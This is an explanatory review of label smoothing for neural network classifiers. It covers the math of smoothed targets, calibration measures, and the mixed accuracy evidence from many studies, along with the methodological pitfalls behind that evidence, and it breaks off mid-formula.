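# Does label smoothing reliably improve accuracy or calibration? The mixed evidence and the proposed explanations

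## What label smoothing does to the training target, and how its effects are measured

Label smoothing slightly changes the targets used to train a neural network classifier. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each of K possible classes. In ordinary training, the target probability is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing takes a small fixed share of the probability, often a tenth, from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all K classes. It is easy to implement, and many practitioners use it because they believe it raises accuracy and brings a model's confidence closer to how often the model is right. Experiments support each belief in some settings and contradict it in others, and part of the disagreement comes from what the experimenters chose to measure.

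### The smoothed target

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, the logit z_k. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so only the differences between logits matter.

Training compares these probabilities with a target distribution q. A hard target, also known as a one-hot label, puts probability 1 on the labelled class and 0 on the rest. The usual measure of the mismatch is cross-entropy:

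H(q, p) = −(q_1 ln p_1 + … + q_K ln p_K)

With a hard target every term but one drops out, and the loss on an example is −ln p_y, where y is the labelled class. Label smoothing keeps the same loss and replaces the target:

target = (1 − α) × one-hot + α/K

The number α is the smoothing strength. With ten classes and α = 0.1, smoothing spreads 0.1 evenly over all ten classes, so the labelled class gets 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01. Some papers, such as *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), instead put 1 − ε on the labelled class and divide ε among only the other classes. With K classes, the two recipes match when ε = α(K − 1)/K, so the difference is negligible with a thousand classes.

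Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, a paper about the Inception family of image-recognition networks. They described it as the average effect of replacing the true label, with probability α, with one drawn at random from all the classes. They expected it to help for two reasons. First, a network that learns to give full probability to every training label may overfit, fitting the training set in ways that do not carry over to new data. Second, hard targets drive the largest logit far away from the others, while the gradient on any one logit, p_k minus the target for class k, never exceeds 1 in size. A very wide gap can therefore close only slowly, which they thought would make the network less able to adapt.

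On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, they found that α = 0.1 lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. They reported only error rates, so they did not test either reason separately. Other researchers adopted the method anyway. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) listed later uses in many leading image classifiers, speech recognition and machine translation, and wrote that little was known about why or when it worked.

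### The loss and its minimum

Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the smoothed loss splits into two parts, as Szegedy and colleagues pointed out:

smoothed loss = (1 − α) × H(one-hot, p) + α × H(uniform, p)

The first part is the ordinary loss with a slightly lower weight. The second is the cross-entropy against the uniform distribution, which is smallest when all K probabilities are equal and grows without limit as any of them approaches zero.

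Two predictions on the same ten-class example show the effect. Prediction A gives the labelled class 0.91 and each other class 0.01. Prediction B gives the labelled class 0.9991 and each other class 0.0001. Under hard targets, B has the lower loss, 0.0009 compared with 0.094 for A. Under smoothing with α = 0.1, A has the lower loss, 0.50 compared with 0.83 for B, and nearly all of B's loss comes from the nine tiny probabilities. A's 0.50 is also the lowest value the smoothed loss can take here. Because a smoothed training loss never gets near zero, comparing it directly with a hard-target training loss is not meaningful.

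Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, rewrote the split in terms of logits. The logarithm of the softmax denominator appears in both cross-entropies and cancels, which leaves

smoothed loss = H(one-hot, p) + α × (z_y − average logit)

In this form, smoothing penalizes how far the labelled class's logit is above the average. The penalty applies even when the network ranks another class first, and Zhou and colleagues base an objection to the method on this.

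The best logits follow in a few steps. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the target. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. Setting the ratio of the labelled class to any other class equal to the ratio in the target gives

exp(gap) = (1 − α + α/K) / (α/K) = 1 + K(1 − α)/α

gap = ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln 91 (about 4.51) for ten classes, or by ln 9001 (about 9.11) for a thousand.

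| Smoothing strength α | Best gap, K = 10 | Best gap, K = 100 | Best gap, K = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard targets) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 0.05 | 5.25 | 7.55 | 9.85 |
| 0.1 | 4.51 | 6.80 | 9.11 |
| 0.2 | 3.71 | 5.99 | 8.29 |

With hard targets, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. In the ten-class case, it is 0.094 at a gap of 4.51 and 0.0004 at a gap of 10, and no finite gap brings it to zero. With any positive α, the loss is lowest at a finite gap. This best gap is not very sensitive to α. Halving α from 0.1 to 0.05 raises it by about 0.75, whereas going from ten classes to a thousand raises it by 4.6.

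Trained networks come close to this value. He et al. trained two copies of ResNet-50-D, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, one with smoothing and one without, and measured the gap between the largest logit and the average of the rest on the validation images. With smoothing, the gaps centred on the theoretical value of about 9.1 and had fewer extreme values. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) analysed the simpler case of a linear classifier in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*. If a linear boundary can separate the classes, training on hard targets makes the weights grow without bound. With smoothing, each example has a finite best logit. A linear model generally cannot match it for every example, so training clusters the logits around it as tightly as the data allow.

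The formula also affects confidence, the probability a model gives to the class it predicts. Suppose inputs of a certain kind belong to some class 80% of the time. With ten classes and α = 0.1 again, the average smoothed target for that class is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.01 = 0.73. If the class were certain, the target would be 0.91. A network that matched the smoothed targets perfectly, on both training data and new data, would therefore be underconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that networks trained on hard targets tend to be overconfident on new data. Because smoothing lowers confidence, it can bring confidence into line with accuracy if the two errors are about the same size, but the formula doesn't ensure that they are.

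Models also vary in how overconfident they are without label smoothing. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that large models trained for a single pass over a very large dataset are often well calibrated without any correction, while training for many passes, including fine-tuning, still tends to produce miscalibrated models. If a model is only slightly overconfident to begin with, smoothing has little to correct and can make it underconfident.

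### Measures of success

Accuracy is the share of test examples for which the model gives the labelled class the highest probability. It depends only on which logit is largest, not by how much.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are right. A test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions by confidence into bins, commonly fifteen of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every bin lies on the diagonal. Bins below the diagonal show overconfidence, because their accuracy is lower than their confidence.

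Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin and averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.95 and 51 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.85. Forty have confidence 0.65 and 24 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and

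ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

ECE uses absolute differences, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If 28 of the second group had been right instead of 24, the model would have been underconfident there by 0.05 and the ECE would still have been 0.08. A smoothed network and a hard-target network can therefore have the same ECE even if one is underconfident and the other overconfident. The reliability diagram shows the difference.

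ECE also depends on how predictions are binned. Overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out when they fall in the same bin, and Berta and colleagues describe binned estimates of calibration error as biased. Small differences in ECE between two models therefore deserve some caution. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) surveys several alternatives, including a version of ECE whose bins each hold the same number of predictions.

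Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the hard-target cross-entropy on held-out data, averaged over examples. It depends on the probability the model gave to the labelled class, whether or not the model ranked that class first. The loss on an example is 0.105 if that probability is 0.9, 0.69 if it is 0.5 and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Expected NLL is lowest only when the model gives the true probabilities. The smoothed loss is lowest at different probabilities, as the figures of 0.73 and 0.91 show.

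Many comparisons of calibration depend on temperature scaling, a correction applied after training. It divides all the logits by a single positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Researchers usually choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data. Dividing by T does not change the order of the logits, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same.

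### Why the measures can disagree

A low ECE alone does not show that a model is useful. Suppose a model ignores its input and gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, breaking the tie by always choosing the first. On a test set where the classes are equally common, its confidence is 0.1 and its accuracy is 10%, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, even though its predictions are useless. The problem does show up in its NLL, which is 2.3.

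Guo and colleagues found a milder version of the same conflict when comparing two real networks, LeNet-5, which is small and has an old design, and ResNet-110, which is modern and much deeper. The figures below are from their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes. Both networks were trained on hard targets.

| Network | Test error | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, as trained | 44.9% | 4.9% | 1.66 |
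| LeNet-5, temperature scaled | 44.9% | 2.0% | 1.66 |
| ResNet-110, as trained | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.50 |
| ResNet-110, temperature scaled | 27.8% | 1.3% | 1.04 |

Before temperature scaling, ResNet-110 is far more accurate than LeNet-5 and has a somewhat lower NLL, but its ECE is more than three times as high. Temperature scaling removes most of ResNet-110's calibration error and cuts its NLL by almost a third, without changing any predicted class.

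Test error and NLL can also move in opposite directions within one training run. Guo and colleagues trained a variant of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 and saw test error fall from 29% to 27% over a stretch of training in which test NLL got worse. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident. The extra confidence does no harm on test images the network gets right, but it can sharply increase the loss on those it gets wrong. A mistake that leaves the labelled class with a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the summed NLL, about as much as 98 correct predictions made with a probability of 0.91.

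Berta and colleagues show that the expected NLL of any classifier is the sum of calibration error and refinement error. They measure calibration error by a divergence between distributions, not by the absolute differences used in ECE. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible readjustment of the model's probabilities. It is low when the model's outputs separate the classes well and distinguish clear cases from doubtful ones. When they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, they found that the two errors reached their lowest points at different times.

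Label smoothing changes the training itself, so it can affect either term as well as accuracy, and not necessarily in the same direction. Müller and colleagues found that smoothing with α = 0.1 cut an English-to-German translation model's ECE from 0.056 to 0.019 but made its NLL worse.

Comparing models after temperature scaling, with a separate T for each, helps show where such a difference comes from. The scaling removes most overall overconfidence or underconfidence, and Berta and colleagues use the remaining NLL as their estimate of refinement error. It is therefore harder to show that smoothing improves calibration when the hard-target model's temperature has also been tuned than when the models are used as trained.

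## Accuracy in image and text classification: gains, ties and losses

When α is below 1, label smoothing leaves the labelled class with the largest share of the target, so a network that matched its targets perfectly would choose the same classes with or without smoothing. Any effect on accuracy must therefore come from how real networks, trained imperfectly on limited data, classify new inputs.

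In one simple model there is no effect at all. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, analysed a linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. Smoothing shrinks each label y to (1 − α)y, so training looks for the weights w that minimize the average of

((1 − α)y − w·x)²

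Substituting w = (1 − α)u turns the smoothed loss into (1 − α)² times the average of (y − u·x)², which is the hard-target loss multiplied by a constant. The best weights with smoothing are therefore the hard-target weights multiplied by 1 − α. If the classifier picks a class by the sign of w·x, every prediction stays the same. This guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks trained with cross-entropy, so finding out whether smoothing changes their accuracy requires training both versions and counting the errors.

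### The main comparisons

Most comparisons with repeated runs use small image datasets. In *Towards Understanding Label Smoothing*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100, Stanford Dogs (photographs of 120 breeds) and CUB-2011 (photographs of 200 bird species). For the dogs and birds, they started from a pre-trained network. They mainly studied switching smoothing off partway through training, but they also trained with fixed smoothing and with hard targets, five times each.

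Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) ran a broader study, focused on calibration, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (small colour images of digits), and an eight-layer convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups (news documents in 20 categories). On each data set they compared hard targets with five smoothing strengths from 0.01 to 0.09, using five runs per setting. They also tried two other ways of restraining confidence: a penalty on the size of the logits, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already fits well. They held back part of the data to fit two corrections after training, temperature scaling and histogram binning. Histogram binning replaces the confidence in each bin with the accuracy measured there.

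For their main results, Wang and colleagues chose the smoothing strength α that gave the lowest ECE on the test data. Their accuracy figures are therefore for smoothing tuned for calibration, and tuning for accuracy might have led to a different α.

*FedLAS* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2026) proposed an adaptive form of label smoothing and included the fixed form among its baselines. Hanselle and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog.

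The table gives accuracy in per cent. Where both versions have five runs, the last column gives the difference divided by its standard error, √((s₁² + s₂²)/5), where s₁ and s₂ are the published "±" values, treated here as standard deviations. If smoothing had no effect, a value beyond about 2.3 in either direction would occur by chance roughly one time in twenty.

| Source | Data set | Model | α | Runs | Hard targets | Smoothed | Difference | In standard errors |
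|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, quoting Szegedy and colleagues | ImageNet | Inception-v2 | 0.1 | not stated | 76.9 | 77.2 | +0.3 | – |
| Müller and colleagues | ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 0.1 | not stated | 80.9 | 80.9 | 0.0 | – |
| Müller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 0.1 | not stated | 86.8 ± 0.2 | 86.7 ± 0.3 | −0.1 | – |
| Müller and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 0.1 | 5 | 72.14 ± 0.29 | 72.68 ± 0.34 | +0.54 | 2.7 |
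| Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 5 | 76.87 ± 0.04 | 77.77 ± 0.18 | +0.90 | 11 |
| Xu and colleagues | Stanford Dogs | ResNet-18 | 0.4 | 5 | 82.31 ± 0.18 | 82.80 ± 0.07 | +0.49 | 5.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | CUB-2011 | ResNet-18 | 0.4 | 5 | 75.31 ± 0.25 | 76.97 ± 0.19 | +1.66 | 12 |
| Wang and colleagues | SVHN | ResNet-32 | 0.01 | 5 | 95.00 ± 0.27 | 95.21 ± 0.23 | +0.21 | 1.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 0.05 | 5 | 90.46 ± 0.23 | 90.09 ± 0.41 | −0.37 | −1.8 |
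| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | 0.09 | 5 | 64.64 ± 0.43 | 63.73 ± 0.67 | −0.91 | −2.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 Newsgroups | 8-layer CNN | 0.07 | 5 | 72.85 ± 0.89 | 72.81 ± 0.26 | −0.04 | −0.1 |
| Bahavan and colleagues | Average of Tiny-ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | 0.05 or 0.1 | 3 (smoothed only) | 78.74 | 79.69 | +0.95 | – |
| Bahavan and colleagues | FGVC-Aircraft | ResNet-101 | 0.05 | 1 | 87.42 | 88.39 | +0.97 | – |
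| Bahavan and colleagues | FGVC-Aircraft | ViT-B/16 | 0.05 | 1 | 68.01 | 69.21 | +1.20 | – |
| Bahavan and colleagues | CUB-2011 | ResNet-101 | 0.05 | 1 | 70.83 | 71.72 | +0.89 | – |
| Bahavan and colleagues | CUB-2011 | ViT-B/16 | 0.05 | 1 | 65.62 | 82.74 | +17.12 | – |
| Hanselle and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-18 | 0.005 to 0.079 | 1 | 75.2 | 74.9 | −0.3 | – |

(Wang and colleagues list α = 0.09 for 20 Newsgroups in their main table, but the figures match those they give elsewhere for 0.07.)

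Of the eight comparisons with five runs each with and without label smoothing, four show a gain too large to attribute to chance in training, three show no clear difference, and one shows a borderline loss. Most of the gains are between half a point and one point, and the largest based on repeated runs is 1.66 points, on the bird photographs.

All four clear gains come from data sets with at least 100 classes. The ten-class and twenty-class sets in the table show ties or small losses. This suggests that label smoothing may help more when there are many classes, but Inception-v4 gained nothing on a thousand classes, and the borderline loss is on CIFAR-100, where two other groups found gains.

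The ImageNet rows are hard to judge alone because they include no measure of spread. Kornblith and colleagues (2020) provide better-controlled evidence in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They cite earlier reports that label smoothing and some other losses beat ordinary cross-entropy on ImageNet. After carefully tuning the hyperparameters of each loss, they confirmed that several alternatives beat it by a statistically significant margin. The gains did not carry over when they reused the networks' features for other tasks.

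### Different kinds of error

Top-1 accuracy, the measure in the table, counts a prediction as right only if the labelled class ranks first, while top-5 accuracy counts it as right if that class is among the five highest. In Xu and colleagues' runs, one measure rose and the other fell on two of the three data sets.

| Data set | α | Top-1, hard targets | Top-1, smoothed | Top-5, hard targets | Top-5, smoothed |
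|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 76.87 | 77.77 | 93.47 | 93.55 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.4 | 82.31 | 82.80 | 97.76 | 97.41 |
| CUB-2011 | 0.4 | 75.31 | 76.97 | 93.14 | 92.73 |

The fall in top-5 accuracy on Stanford Dogs is about seven standard errors, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it. The fall on CUB-2011 is just under three standard errors and so less certain. The reason may be that top-5 accuracy depends on how the network ranks the classes below its first choice, while label smoothing pushes the logits of all the wrong classes toward the same value. Both falls occurred with strong smoothing (α = 0.4). With α = 0.1, top-5 accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-100, and the top-5 error of Szegedy and colleagues' Inception-v2 fell slightly, from 6.3% to 6.1%. But the data sets differed as well as α, so we can't tell from these runs which of the two made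 the difference.

*Authors' response for paper "When Does Label Smoothing Help?"*, Müller and colleagues' reply to the paper's reviewers, breaks down the mistakes their CIFAR-100 network made. The 100 classes form 20 groups of five related classes, so a mistake can be "fine" (the wrong class in the right group) or "coarse" (the wrong group). On 10,000 test images, smoothing cut the average number of mistakes from 2,786 to 2,732. The whole gain came from coarse mistakes, which fell from 1,577 to 1,515. Fine mistakes went from 1,209 to 1,217, a change well within their spread. Müller and colleagues found this unintuitive and wanted more experiments before treating it as a consistent effect. The result counts against one reviewer's suggestion that smoothing helps mainly by separating look-alike classes.

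### The same data set, opposite results

On CIFAR-10, the effect of label smoothing on accuracy depended on the network. Müller and colleagues varied the smoothing strength α over a wide range in a study of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. ResNet-56, the more accurate of their two networks, kept improving up to α = 0.6, where the labelled class has a target of only 0.46 and each of the other nine has a target of 0.06. AlexNet, which has far fewer layers, became slightly less accurate with smoothing.

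It is unclear whether smoothing helps deep networks and hurts shallow ones. When a reviewer asked about AlexNet, Müller and colleagues replied that the effect of one setting is hard to separate from the effects of others, such as the learning rate schedule and weight decay, because they are not independent. They had deliberately kept the schedule and other settings the same to compare two kinds of target fairly, and did not retune AlexNet for smoothing.

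Wang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 run the other way from those for ResNet-56. Their average accuracy at every strength was as follows.

| Data set | Hard targets | α = 0.01 | α = 0.03 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.07 | α = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.00 | 95.21 | 95.19 | 95.18 | 95.22 | 95.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.46 | 90.42 | 90.33 | 90.09 | 90.15 | 89.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.64 | 63.85 | 64.29 | 64.11 | 64.28 | 63.73 |
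| 20 Newsgroups | 72.85 | 59.76 | 73.49 | 73.90 | 72.81 | 72.81 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy tends to fall as α grows, and the drop at α = 0.09 is more than three standard errors. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy is lower at all five smoothing strengths than with hard targets, but the strength with the best calibration, 0.09, happens to have the lowest accuracy. The drop is 0.91 points there but only 0.35 at α = 0.03, which is too small to distinguish from the spread. Part of the drop in the main table therefore comes from choosing α for calibration.

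The training recipe accounts for much of the rest. Wang and colleagues trained in batches of 512 images, then later repeated some runs with batches of 128. The smaller batches raised the accuracy of ResNet-32 with hard targets on CIFAR-100 from 64.64% to 67.23%. Smoothing with α = 0.09 now gave 67.50%, a small gain instead of a loss. With smoothing, the deeper ResNet-110 also improved, from 75.32% to 75.79%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was still lower with smoothing, falling from 92.24% to 91.64% for ResNet-32 and from 94.48% to 94.27% for ResNet-110. None of these four differences exceeds two standard errors. On CIFAR-100, changing the batch size shifted ResNet-32's accuracy by 2.6 points, several times as much as smoothing did.

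### Text and few-shot learning

There is less evidence on text classification. In Wang and colleagues' 20 Newsgroups runs, smoothing with α = 0.05 was about one point more accurate than hard targets, and larger values made no difference. At α = 0.01, average accuracy was only 59.76%, with a spread of ±27.27. Those two numbers fit four ordinary runs at about 73% and one that failed to learn and stayed near 5%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 20 classes. A single failed run is little evidence about smoothing, but in a study with only one run per setting, it could easily have led to the wrong conclusion.

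Hanselle and colleagues also trained a small model to predict which of two replies in a conversation people prefer. They trained it on preferences about helpfulness and tested it on preferences about harmlessness, a difficult change of task. Hard targets gave an error of 49.0%, and smoothing, with α chosen on the helpfulness data, gave 48.0%. Guessing would give 50%, so neither model is much use and the one-point improvement means little in practice.

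In few-shot learning, a model has to recognize new classes from a few labelled examples of each. Seo, Jung and Lee (2020), in *Self-Augmentation*, tried label smoothing in this setting because it is another way of perturbing a network's outputs, and found it ineffective. Accuracy dropped significantly when they combined it with self-distillation, in which a network learns partly from its own predictions. Xu and colleagues cite this result somewhat more broadly, as a significant drop with label smoothing, although the drop appears to have occurred only with the combination.

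### Run-to-run spread

Two runs of the same training code rarely give the same accuracy, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) summarizes a measurement of this variation on ImageNet by Picard (2021). Over 50 random seeds, the accuracy of ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the best and worst runs were 0.5 points apart. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. If Inception-v2 varies in the same way, its gain of 0.3 points is about twice that, so a real gain is likely but its size is very uncertain. The tie for Inception-v4 is compatible with a small gain or none.

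Accuracy can vary much more between seeds on smaller or more ambiguous data. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), which compares smoothed labels with the real distribution of human answers, reports an accuracy of 76.9% for a classifier trained on hard labels, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points over five seeds. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of half a point at two standard errors would take about 80 runs each with and without smoothing. Five runs can rule out a large effect, but they can't show whether smoothing gives the sort of gain reported on images.

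Averaging over seeds also doesn't remove the luck in which test images were chosen. For a model with 77% accuracy on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, the standard error from this choice is about 0.4 points. It is smaller for the difference between two models that make many of the same mistakes, but it isn't zero. The values of 11 and 12 in the main table therefore overstate the certainty that Xu and colleagues' gains would be the same size on new photographs. The same 2026 summary describes a related finding by Jordan (2023) that a seed's accuracy on one test set was almost unrelated to its accuracy on another (the correlation was 3.1%). Picking the best of several runs therefore mostly selects for luck on one test set.

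### Choosing α on the test data

Trying several values of α and reporting the one with the highest test accuracy biases the comparison toward smoothing, because hard targets are tested only once. If five values of α have the same true accuracy, and their measured accuracies vary independently with a standard deviation of s, the highest measurement will overstate the true accuracy by 1.16 × s on average. With single runs on ImageNet and s = 0.1 points, smoothing would appear to improve accuracy by about 0.12 points even if it had no effect.

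Xu and colleagues state that they fixed α at the value that worked best for smoothing, but not which data they used to choose it. On Stanford Dogs and CUB-2011 they also report the highest test accuracy in each run, whereas a user without test labels would have to take the final network or choose one on separate validation data. They did this for hard targets too, so its effect on the comparison may largely cancel out. If they used test data to choose α, that could also have inflated the gains from smoothing. Their averages over five runs have standard errors of roughly 0.1 points or less, so picking the best of a handful of α values could add perhaps 0.1 points. That is too little to explain gains of 0.90 and 1.66 points. It could matter more for the 0.49-point gain on Stanford Dogs, but would probably not remove it.

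Hanselle and colleagues tested the effect of selection directly. They gave every method the same number of settings and chose among them in three ways. These are the error rates on corrupted images, averaged over three repeats of the whole search.

| Data used to choose α | Error, hard targets | Error, smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean validation images | 25.1% | 25.8% |
| Images with other groups of corruption | 25.1% | 25.3% |
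| Images with the same group of corruption as the test | 25.1% | 24.5% |

Smoothing loses under the first two rules and wins under the third. The third rule serves as an ideal reference because it requires labelled data of exactly the kind the model will encounter. The 1.3-point gap between the best and worst rules is larger than most effects in the main table. The comparison uses corrupted images, and selecting on clean data for a clean test set should cause less trouble. Still, it shows that the choice of validation data can determine whether smoothing appears to help.

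For their main results, Wang and colleagues also chose α on the test data, but by ECE rather than accuracy. Their accuracy figures therefore aren't biased in favor of smoothing and may understate the accuracy it can achieve.

### Weak baselines

Comparisons can also go wrong because of the hard-target results. Bahavan and colleagues report an average gain of 0.95 points, but they copied the hard-target figures from an earlier paper and trained the smoothed networks themselves, over three seeds. Although they followed the earlier paper's training protocol, small differences in software or hardware may remain, and the comparison can't separate their effect from that of smoothing.

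The paper's most striking result is on the bird dataset CUB-2011, where label smoothing raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 65.62% with hard targets to 82.74%. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, an image classifier built on the transformer design used in language models. All eight of the other methods tested on that task reached between 74.6% and 83.6%, including several that do not smooth labels. The hard-target run is so far below the rest that it probably trained badly, perhaps because of an unsuitable learning rate. Hard-target training may instead be fragile in this setting, but the result comes from a single seed, which is not enough to tell. Over the four tests on aircraft and birds, smoothing gains 5.0 points on average with this result and 1.0 without it.

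A fair comparison would tune the learning rate, weight decay and training length separately with and without label smoothing, and would also tune α for the smoothed version. Of the experiments here, Kornblith and colleagues' comes closest to this, so it deserves more weight even though it offers no striking number. Xu and colleagues used the same learning rates for both versions, which keeps the comparison simple, but a setting that suits one version may not suit the other.

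### Weight decay, mixup and longer training

A network that already uses other methods to discourage overfitting may gain less from label smoothing. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, overlaps most clearly with smoothing. Smaller weights tend to produce smaller logits, and smoothing also discourages large gaps between logits, so a baseline with strong weight decay may already have some of the benefit.

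Some researchers remove other regularization methods to see the effect of label smoothing more clearly. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025), for example, leaves out weight decay on CIFAR-10 and several kinds of data augmentation on a set of flower photographs. This is sensible for studying a mechanism, but a gain measured this way probably overstates what smoothing would add to a complete training recipe.

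Müller and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with hard targets and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. It misclassified 0.67% of the test digits. With label smoothing instead of dropout, the error rate was 0.59%. This suggests that smoothing was at least as good a regularizer as dropout there, but it doesn't show how adding smoothing would affect accuracy if dropout were kept.

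Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with the two labels blended in the same proportions, so it also softens the targets. For the linear model with squared error, Hanselle and colleagues proved that adding mixup to label smoothing leaves the best weights unchanged, at the hard-target weights times 1 − α. They also showed that such results can fail for other losses and models. In their CIFAR-10-C experiments, the error was 23.8% with mixup alone and 24.2% with mixup and smoothing. Combining the two therefore showed no benefit, and the 0.4-point difference is close to the seed-to-seed standard deviation of about 0.3 points that they measured for hard targets.

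Other combinations looked better. Training on images altered to make the network fail gave an error of 20.8% alone and 18.9% with smoothing. Adding mixup to that pair lowered the error to 15.7%, the lowest of all 32 combinations. However, these are single runs, and each combination used its own best settings, so the strengths of the other methods could also have changed when smoothing was added. Hanselle and colleagues retrained a few combinations over five seeds. In one pair that differed only in whether smoothing was included, the errors were 18.2% without it and 18.3% with it.

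Training length can distort a comparison too. In a pilot study, Hanselle and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the labels wrong, using hard targets, smoothing and mixup. They give figures for mixup, whose advantage over hard targets was 1.8 percentage points after 60 epochs (passes through the training data), 5.9 after 120 and 7.2 after 180. When they used validation data to choose the length of each run, the advantage was only 1.9 points. Most of the apparent gain from longer training arose because the hard-target network had trained past its best point and begun to fit the wrong labels.

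The same could happen with smoothing, particularly when labels are noisy, although those figures do not show whether it does. Stopping too soon is also a problem. In the pilot, the ranking of the settings after 20 epochs was nearly the reverse of the ranking after 180 (correlation −0.8), so an early comparison would have rejected the settings that eventually did best.

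## Tighter clusters and smaller logits as an explanation

One explanation for the gains is that label smoothing acts as a regularizer, reducing overfitting by limiting the network's confidence, which keeps the logits small, and by packing the features of each class more closely together. Both effects appear consistently in trained networks, but it is less clear that they explain why accuracy rises in some experiments and not in others.

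### Penalizing confidence directly

If smoothing works by limiting confidence, then penalizing confidence directly should work about as well. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, tried this using entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

entropy(p) = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_K ln p_K)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes have equal probability. The confidence penalty subtracts β times the entropy from the ordinary loss, which raises the loss for confident predictions relative to less confident ones.

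The penalty is closely related to label smoothing through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on the order in which they are compared. Dividing the smoothed loss by 1 − α leaves the ordinary loss plus α/(1 − α) times KL(uniform ‖ p), up to a constant. The confidence penalty adds β times KL(p ‖ uniform) instead:

KL(uniform ‖ p) = H(uniform, p) − ln K

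KL(p ‖ uniform) = ln K − entropy(p)

The order matters most for very confident predictions, because the smoothing term penalizes tiny probabilities much more heavily than the confidence term does. Suppose there are ten classes, and a prediction gives one class 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The two terms are then almost equal, with the smoothing term at 1.85 and the confidence term at 1.80. If the prediction sharpens to 0.9991 and 0.0001, the smoothing term more than triples to 5.99, while the confidence term rises only to 2.29 and can never exceed ln 10, about 2.30.

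On images, Pereyra and colleagues found little difference between label smoothing and the confidence penalty. On MNIST, the error was 1.28% with dropout, 1.23% with smoothing and 1.17% with the penalty, each with an uncertainty of 0.06 points. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, adding smoothing to a network with dropout reduced the error from 7.04% to 6.89%, and adding the penalty instead reduced it to 6.77%. With data augmentation, neither the penalty nor dropout reduced the error.

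Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, built a continuous family of penalties with these two methods at its ends. For a number s between 0 and 1, with u the uniform distribution, the penalty is

[entropy((1 − s)u + s p) − (1 − s) entropy(u) − s entropy(p)] / (s(1 − s))

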